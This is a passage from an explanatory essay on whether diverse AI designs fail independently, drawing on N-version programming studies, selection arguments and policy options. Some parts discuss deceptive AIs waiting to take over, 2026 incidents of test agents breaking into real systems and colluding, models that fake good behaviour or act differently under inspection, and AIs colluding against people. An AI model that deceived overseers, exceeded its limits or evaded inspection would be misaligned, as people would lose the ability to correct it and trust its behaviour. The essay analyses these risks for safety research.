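In between, the systems might share some causes of failure but not others. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common cause, such as a fault in training data they all use, makes all ten dangerous. To keep the total for each system at 10%, each also needs a chance of about 5.3% of developing a flaw of its own. Then

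P(at least one system is flawed) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.947¹⁰ = 45%

P(all ten are flawed) = 5%, plus a negligible amount

| Flaws | At least one system flawed | Six or more flawed | All ten flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.015% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half shared | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last column applies when harm requires every system to fail. For example, a company might have one AI prepare its accounts and nine others audit them, so a fraud succeeds only if all ten take part or miss it. That is almost impossible if the ten designs are independent, but the risk is 10% if they are copies. Dung and Mai use the same figures for ten safeguards around one AI. If the safeguards always fail together, they are worse than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. The middle column applies when the systems decide by majority vote.

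The first column matters when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If any flawed system could help someone start a pandemic, ten different designs would be more dangerous than ten copies of one design, with a risk of 65% instead of 10%.

Many real cases would lie between these extremes, because sound systems could help people detect and stop a flawed one. Let c be the chance that a flawed system causes a catastrophe despite the sound ones, and suppose that ten flawed copies would certainly cause one. If each flawed system acts separately, the risk from ten independent designs is

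1 − (1 − 0.1c)¹⁰

This equals the copies' risk of 10% when c is about 10.5%. Variety is therefore safer than uniformity only if sound systems stop a flawed one more than about nine times in ten.

In the half-shared case, the common cause raises the chance that all ten designs fail from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 20. Adding another 90 designs with the same common cause would leave it at 1 in 20. Someone who relies on variety for safety should therefore put more effort into finding common causes than into adding designs.

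The example also assumes that similarity doesn't change how often a design is flawed. If everyone used one design, researchers could concentrate their testing on it. If this reduced its chance of a flaw from 10% to 1%, ten copies would be safer than ten less thoroughly tested designs when one failure is enough to cause harm. The copies would also be safer than the half-shared designs, even when harm requires all ten to fail.

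### Do different designs fail independently?

Software engineers began studying this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority result becomes the output. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, at least two fail together in only about three cases per million.

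Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss the programs with one another. After every program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million randomly generated cases.

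Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

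The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of those two possibilities. Separating the programmers didn't prevent this, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

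Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently still make mistakes in the same places. Another possibility is that testing catches individual slips but misses common misconceptions. If testing has that effect on AI systems too, the flaws left at release will be more likely to be shared across systems than the ones it removed.

The experiment was limited to one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

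*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. It used the same specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 preliminary tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in the million cases that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

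The most common mistake was in a condition that tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Programs from different companies' agents made this mistake. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

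Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million cases. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single-program average. The worst group failed only 419 times. Variety therefore protected well against one unusually bad program, but much less against a mistake that many programs shared.

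Even a better result wouldn't have shown that the systems fail independently at the very low failure rates that matter for a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that all ten systems fail together less than once in 10 billion cases, someone would have to run about 30 billion cases without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail.

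These experiments concern programming errors, which are very different from dangerous goals, but they show that a hard problem can produce shared failures even without copying. AI developers all face the hard problem of defining a reward that fully captures what people want, and none of them knows how to do it. Their models also learn from overlapping data and already share some mistakes. Tieman and Markou warn that counting companies or model families can overstate how varied a group of models is. The half-shared case is therefore a better starting point than the independent one, even though its 5% figure is invented.

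### Would today's safety research still apply?

Similar designs make it easier to reuse safety research. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for working on aligning what he called prosaic AI, meaning advanced AI built with methods much like current ones and without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. Researchers can use existing models to test ideas for aligning such a system. If designs remain similar, a method for detecting deception in one company's model has a good chance of working on another's, and findings about today's models have a good chance of applying to their successors.

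Safety methods designed for the same kind of model may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and asked which of seven conditions could make each of them fail. Three methods fit easily into present-day post-training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions:

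- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Something in training sets off emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

A company that used all three methods would therefore have less protection than it might expect from three methods. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty, is not vulnerable to three of these conditions, but it could still fail if a model became deceptive early or generalised badly. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They judged whether each method could fail, but did not measure how often it does.

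Bengio's Scientist AI has fewer of these weaknesses because it would not be an agent and its training would depart from the usual sequence. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to use it. They also leave open whether a capable enough system of this kind would develop goals anyway.

A new paradigm could make some current safety research obsolete. Representation engineering, for example, might not work on a system whose dangerous behaviour had no stable internal representation. Safety researchers have been slow to catch up with past paradigms, and the next one could arrive within a few years.

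If AI research moved to a new paradigm, some dangers could disappear along with the methods for preventing them. Dung and Mai see no particular reason to expect emergent misalignment in systems trained without pretraining and reinforcement learning. The new paradigm would bring its own dangers, but they might not be the ones that current methods fail to prevent.

How much existing research would apply to a new design depends on what changes. Replacing ordinary attention with linear attention changes the architecture but not the rewards that shape a model's behaviour, so most findings about how models exploit rewards should still apply. Training an agent entirely by trial and error would be a larger change, even if the agent were a transformer. The lesson that a system can earn high rewards without doing what its designers intended should still hold, because it doesn't depend on pretraining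 or a particular architecture.

### Warnings and the incidents of 2026

Hubinger and Shah also disagreed about whether we would see dangerous behaviour before it was too late. Hubinger thought that deceptive AIs with similar goals would have no reason to act early. An AI that expects its replacement to share its goals can wait, while one that expects its replacement to want something different may take a desperate risk. Another participant in the discussion compared this to a mutiny, in which the crew's discontent and strength grow gradually but the captain gets no warning, because the crew keeps quiet until it is strong enough to take over the ship.

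Shah replied that people deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world, and he expected AIs to do the same. An incompetent AI might get caught, or researchers might expose a misaligned one in the laboratory. He put the chance of a failure comparable to a crime at 90%, and the chance of an AI trying and failing to take over the world at 20%. For both estimates, he assumed that AI would progress without sudden jumps and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AIs were capable of such damage.

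In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. A person who did the same could face prosecution, so the incidents roughly match the kind of warning Shah had thought 90% likely. Both companies paused some work afterwards, which suggests a warning can change what developers do. But the incidents can't refute Hubinger's prediction about deception, because a system that was successfully hiding its aims would not have revealed them this way.

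The incidents also suggest that Hubinger's expectation that similar AIs will either all defect or all behave may be too strong. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that many of OpenAI's agents had worked together on an attack, while many others in the same test had not taken part.

It is harder to tell whether incidents at two companies show that their models share a flaw. Both companies train agents to keep working until they complete a task, and that could make the agents ignore limits in similar ways. But a faulty test can also cause similar incidents. If a test that should be sealed off is connected to the internet, any sufficiently capable agent told to break into a target might reach a real one, whatever the agent's design. And if two companies hire the same contractor to run their tests, one mistake by that contractor can cause incidents at both. Counting those incidents as independent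 evidence about the models would repeat the error Galton found in Tylor's data.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running several models, including at least one trained very differently, in each contractor's tests, with simulated targets in place of real ones. If every model breaks out of one contractor's test and none breaks out of the others, that contractor's set-up is probably at fault. In that case, changing the model won't help, and the companies need someone else to check the test before it starts. If models with similar training break out wherever they can while the differently trained one stays within its limits, shared training is the better explanation, and a monitor with different training might catch what the similar models miss.

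## Can a variety of AI designs survive, and is it worth protecting?

A monitor with different training can catch mistakes that similar models share, but only if someone keeps building different models. Competition could make that difficult in the long run. If AI systems compete for money, computing power and users, those that gain resources and get copied will become more common, whatever designs people started with.

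### How selection would work

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which one company forbids its AI agent to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options and will tend to earn more, so other companies copy it. Hendrycks expects deception, power-seeking and self-preservation to spread this way without anyone intending it. He calls such traits selfish because they help a design spread at others' expense, whether or not the system has selfish motives.

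The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection in 1970:

- Variation: individuals differ.
- Inheritance: new individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more copies than others.

Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions. They can inherit traits without copying themselves, because developers who train a model from scratch still reuse architectures, data and training methods that worked before.

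An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows how the conditions combine:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z measures a trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, E stands for an average over all systems, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a system's copies and the system. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all agents break rules (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0), and that rule-breakers leave 1.1 copies each and the others 1. The covariance is 0.025 and w̄ is 1.05, so if copies are exact, the share of rule-breakers rises from 50% to 52.4%. If all agents were alike, or all left equally many copies, the covariance would be zero. If half of every agent's copies broke rules, whether or not the original did, the last term would cancel the gain.

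Small advantages compound over generations. With the same 10% advantage, rule-breakers that start as 1% of the population make up 54% of it after 50 generations and over 99% after 100. Hendrycks points out that AI generations could be very short, perhaps minutes if AIs modified their own code.

### Many minds, few originals

The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to produce an enormous number of minds but few kinds of them. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers emulated human brains, or uploads. In his example, an uploaded contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Copying continues until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest level she would accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and her copies do much of the remaining work.

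Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. In his later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), most emulated minds descend from the thousand humans best suited to the work. The range of their values would also narrow, because people willing to work hard for little pay would multiply fastest. He expects selection to favour whoever gets the best long-term return on every investment, including copies, skills and leisure, rather than whoever copies themselves as often as they can.

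The benefits of some variety might outweigh its drawbacks, since Hanson notes that copies who think alike could be at a disadvantage in creative work. But *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that selection on its own makes a population more uniform. Living things counteract this through mutation and by mixing their parents' genes.

The way programs are copied may also affect how much variety survives. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) compares two populations of tiny computer programs. In one, programs had to evolve their own way of copying themselves, and they reached the same solution from several different ancestors. In the other, the system copied them automatically, and the range of ancestors was narrower, even at much higher mutation rates. Today's AI models are more like the second population because people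 copy them. However, such small programs are weak evidence about language models.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom feared that competition would eliminate much of what makes life worthwhile. Play, art and friendship take time, and minds that gave them up could outcompete minds that kept them. Uploaded minds might also replace parts of their own thinking with cheaper specialised services. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of his later book, explains that such minds would become less distinct from one another and might not be conscious.

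### Who does the selecting?

These arguments differ on which traits would prevail. In a critique of Hanson's book, the economics site Econlib (2016) asks why most emulated minds wouldn't be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Employers would choose whom to copy, and would have little reason to choose anyone who might turn against them.

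The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich objected to Hendrycks on similar grounds in 2024. They compared AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose docile animals and control which ones reproduce. Boudry used the comparison again in the title of a 2026 paper, "Domesticated, not feral". He and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be very dangerous.

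Hendrycks's best answer is that buyers can select only for traits they can see. A system that appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful, just as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests and then polluted on the road. Breeding for docility works if docility is easy to recognise, but it is harder to recognise in a system that can detect when it is being tested. People still decide which models to copy, so the comparison with domestication is more accurate for now. It would become less accurate if AI systems began to pay for their own computing power and choose their own successors.

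### What could stop it?

A single dominant power, which Bostrom calls a singleton, could limit selection by controlling who may copy what. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Hanson argues that without a singleton, banning uploads would only delay them until some country allowed them. But a singleton could also impose one design on everyone, so it might end competition without preserving variety.

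Error-free copying would stop new accidental variation, and computers can nearly achieve it by rejecting any copy that differs from the original. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in an attempt to observe evolution. Its small models could copy themselves and pass on variations, but the original version copied itself too well to show whether selection could improve it, so the researchers built a worse copier. Exact copying would still allow selection among existing variants, and engineers or AIs could still change designs deliberately.

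Regulation can work by changing which traits help a system spread. In the earlier example, rule-breakers lose their advantage if regulators catch and remove more than one in eleven of them in each generation before anyone copies them. The remaining rule-breakers will tend to be those hardest to catch, so regulators have to keep improving their methods. Hendrycks recommends aviation as a model, since American regulators approve aircraft designs before use and deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years. But AI systems, unlike aircraft, might behave differently during inspections.

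Hendrycks also suggests an AI "Leviathan", a group of AIs that cooperate, with human help, to restrain any that seek too much power. It would work only while no AI was stronger than all the others combined. Its members might also collude against people, so they need to differ enough not to share the same reason to do so.

### The case for and against variety

The strongest practical reason to protect variety is that it guards against a shared error, but only to the extent that the designs fail independently. Variety also keeps alternatives available. Deep learning was unpopular for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems, which followed handwritten rules. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) uses this history to argue for pursuing several goals, with several approaches to each. If researchers had abandoned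 neural networks entirely, reviving them would have taken longer. The safest design may likewise be one that few people are studying now.

Some philosophers would add that many kinds of mind are worth having for their own sake. Arne Naess, the founder of deep ecology, held that the diversity of living things is valuable in itself, and one could extend that view to artificial minds. A utilitarian would disagree, because utilitarians care only about how well lives go, and a new kind of mind that mostly suffered would make the world worse. The argument from the value of diversity gives more reason not to destroy existing kinds of mind than to create as many new ones as possible.

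The main argument against variety is that every additional design takes up scarce safety work and adds another chance of producing a dangerous system. Variety may also speed up selection. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population adapts faster the more its members vary in fitness.

These arguments support variety more strongly for some uses of AI than for others. A monitor that only reads another system's output and raises an alarm needs fewer powers than an agent with access to bank accounts, so building five different monitors adds less danger than building five such agents. Small experiments with unusual designs are also easy to contain. The case for deploying many kinds of powerful agent is weaker, unless safety researchers have time to study each of them.

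### Funding and computing power

Public funding can keep a neglected design alive. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives government money, began a small programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton, with LeCun and Bengio as members. Neural networks became the dominant approach in AI research within about a decade. Better chips and larger datasets also contributed, so we can't tell how much later this would have happened without the programme.

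Funding a design doesn't guarantee that it will be adopted. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent roughly $400 million from 1982 on computers designed for logical reasoning, but cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. The project influenced what researchers built for ten years, but it didn't change what the industry adopted. The Canadian programme cost far less, which suggests that governments can afford to support several small groups instead of funding only one possible successor.

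Prizes can attract people to new approaches, but may also narrow their efforts. ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to test how well systems learn new tasks, has prizes intended partly to encourage new ideas. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that this approach does more good than harm, because a famous benchmark gives researchers another score to try to raise.

Giving more people access to computing power has so far changed who builds AI models more than how the models are designed. In 2022, over 1,000 researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. In 2025, Swiss universities trained Apertus on a public machine in Lugano. Both projects were unusually open and covered many languages, but both models are transformers. Researchers using public machines full of graphics processors have the same incentives as those using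 company data centres.

Unusual hardware lets researchers study designs that are poorly suited to graphics processors. For example, the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker, a publicly funded computer with a million processor cores, runs networks of simulated nerve cells that exchange brief pulses. No design of this kind yet rivals large language models.

### Developing safer designs first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The order can matter even if every technology will eventually arrive. For example, a good tool for monitoring agents is more useful if it exists before the agents do.

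An early choice can also be hard to reverse. The American navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and that head start helped the design dominate civilian nuclear power. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that other reactor types might have been better if they had received as much investment. Hendrycks gives the internet as another example, because its designers didn't plan for security and decades of patches haven't fully fixed the problem.

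Solar power shows that governments can help a lagging technology catch up. Germany and other countries subsidised solar panels when they were too expensive to compete, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply. Panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. But electricity buyers give up nothing when solar panels replace a coal plant's output at midday, whereas a company that chose a non-agent such as Scientist AI would give up a system that can do the company's work.

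Attempts to support alternative designs in AI are recent. Britain's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to build systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, and Bengio's LawZero is developing Scientist AI. Neither has yet changed how the leading companies build their models.

It is also hard to develop one design without helping another. Bostrom warned in 2014 that research on brain emulation might teach engineers enough about the brain to build brain-like AI before emulation itself is ready, and he considered brain-like AI less safe. Hanson objects to delaying a technology because computers keep improving in the meantime, so the technology can spread more suddenly when it arrives. His objection applies to slowing the dangerous design, but not to speeding up the safer one.

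### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers, stop a dominant company from excluding rivals, or make it share its technology. A 1956 settlement with the American government required the telephone company Bell to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues later found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut out competitors. Making companies share technology can therefore lead to new products if newcomers have a market to sell them in.

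There is no comparable evidence that competition law has changed the architecture of AI models. Blocking a merger between two AI companies keeps both in the market, but both may still train transformers on much the same data. Free access to a leading model's design could make copying more common. Stronger competition also increases the pressure that worries Hendrycks, and competition law can discourage rivals from agreeing to delay a dangerous product.

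### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers may be able to make models' failures more independent without new architectures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train k accurate models from one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same case. For example, if five banks use related models to decide on loans, all five might reject the same reliable borrower, who then gets no loan.

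Let q be the probability that a model makes a mistake on a particular case after training on a random sample. If k models each train on their own independent sample, the probability that they are all wrong is qᵏ. With q = 0.05 and five models, that is about 3 in 10 million. Models that share a sample are more likely to all be wrong, and how much more likely depends on what causes their mistakes.

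If mistakes come from random choices during training, such as the starting weights, then training again with new random choices helps. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are "pointwise replicable". With the random choices fixed, such a method usually gives the same answer on a case after training on a different sample. Let ρ be the largest probability that the answer changes. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples, if q is below one half,

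P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and five models, this limit is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, for at least 90% of samples. Consistency helps to produce variety because, if changing the sample rarely changes an answer, most mistakes must come from the random choices, which differ between runs.

This kind of consistency requires a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data among the models unless the developer needs consistency for another reason. Even with a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves can have a lower joint error than one model trained on everything and used twice. Each model may be less accurate on its own, so a company that cares only about its own results has little reason to accept the split.

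New random choices don't help when the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 belongs to a group whose reliability a model can learn only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 borrowers has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the sample includes nobody from the group, every model trained on it may reject the group's members.

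These theorems concern yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues leave models with shared pretrained parts for future work. The varied mistakes of the 100 BERT copies suggest that new random choices can matter in language models too. A fair test would train one group of language models on the same data and another on separate data, with the same total amount of data for each group, and count how often the models in each group fail together. This would cost far more than the theoretical work, but it wouldn't require a new architecture.
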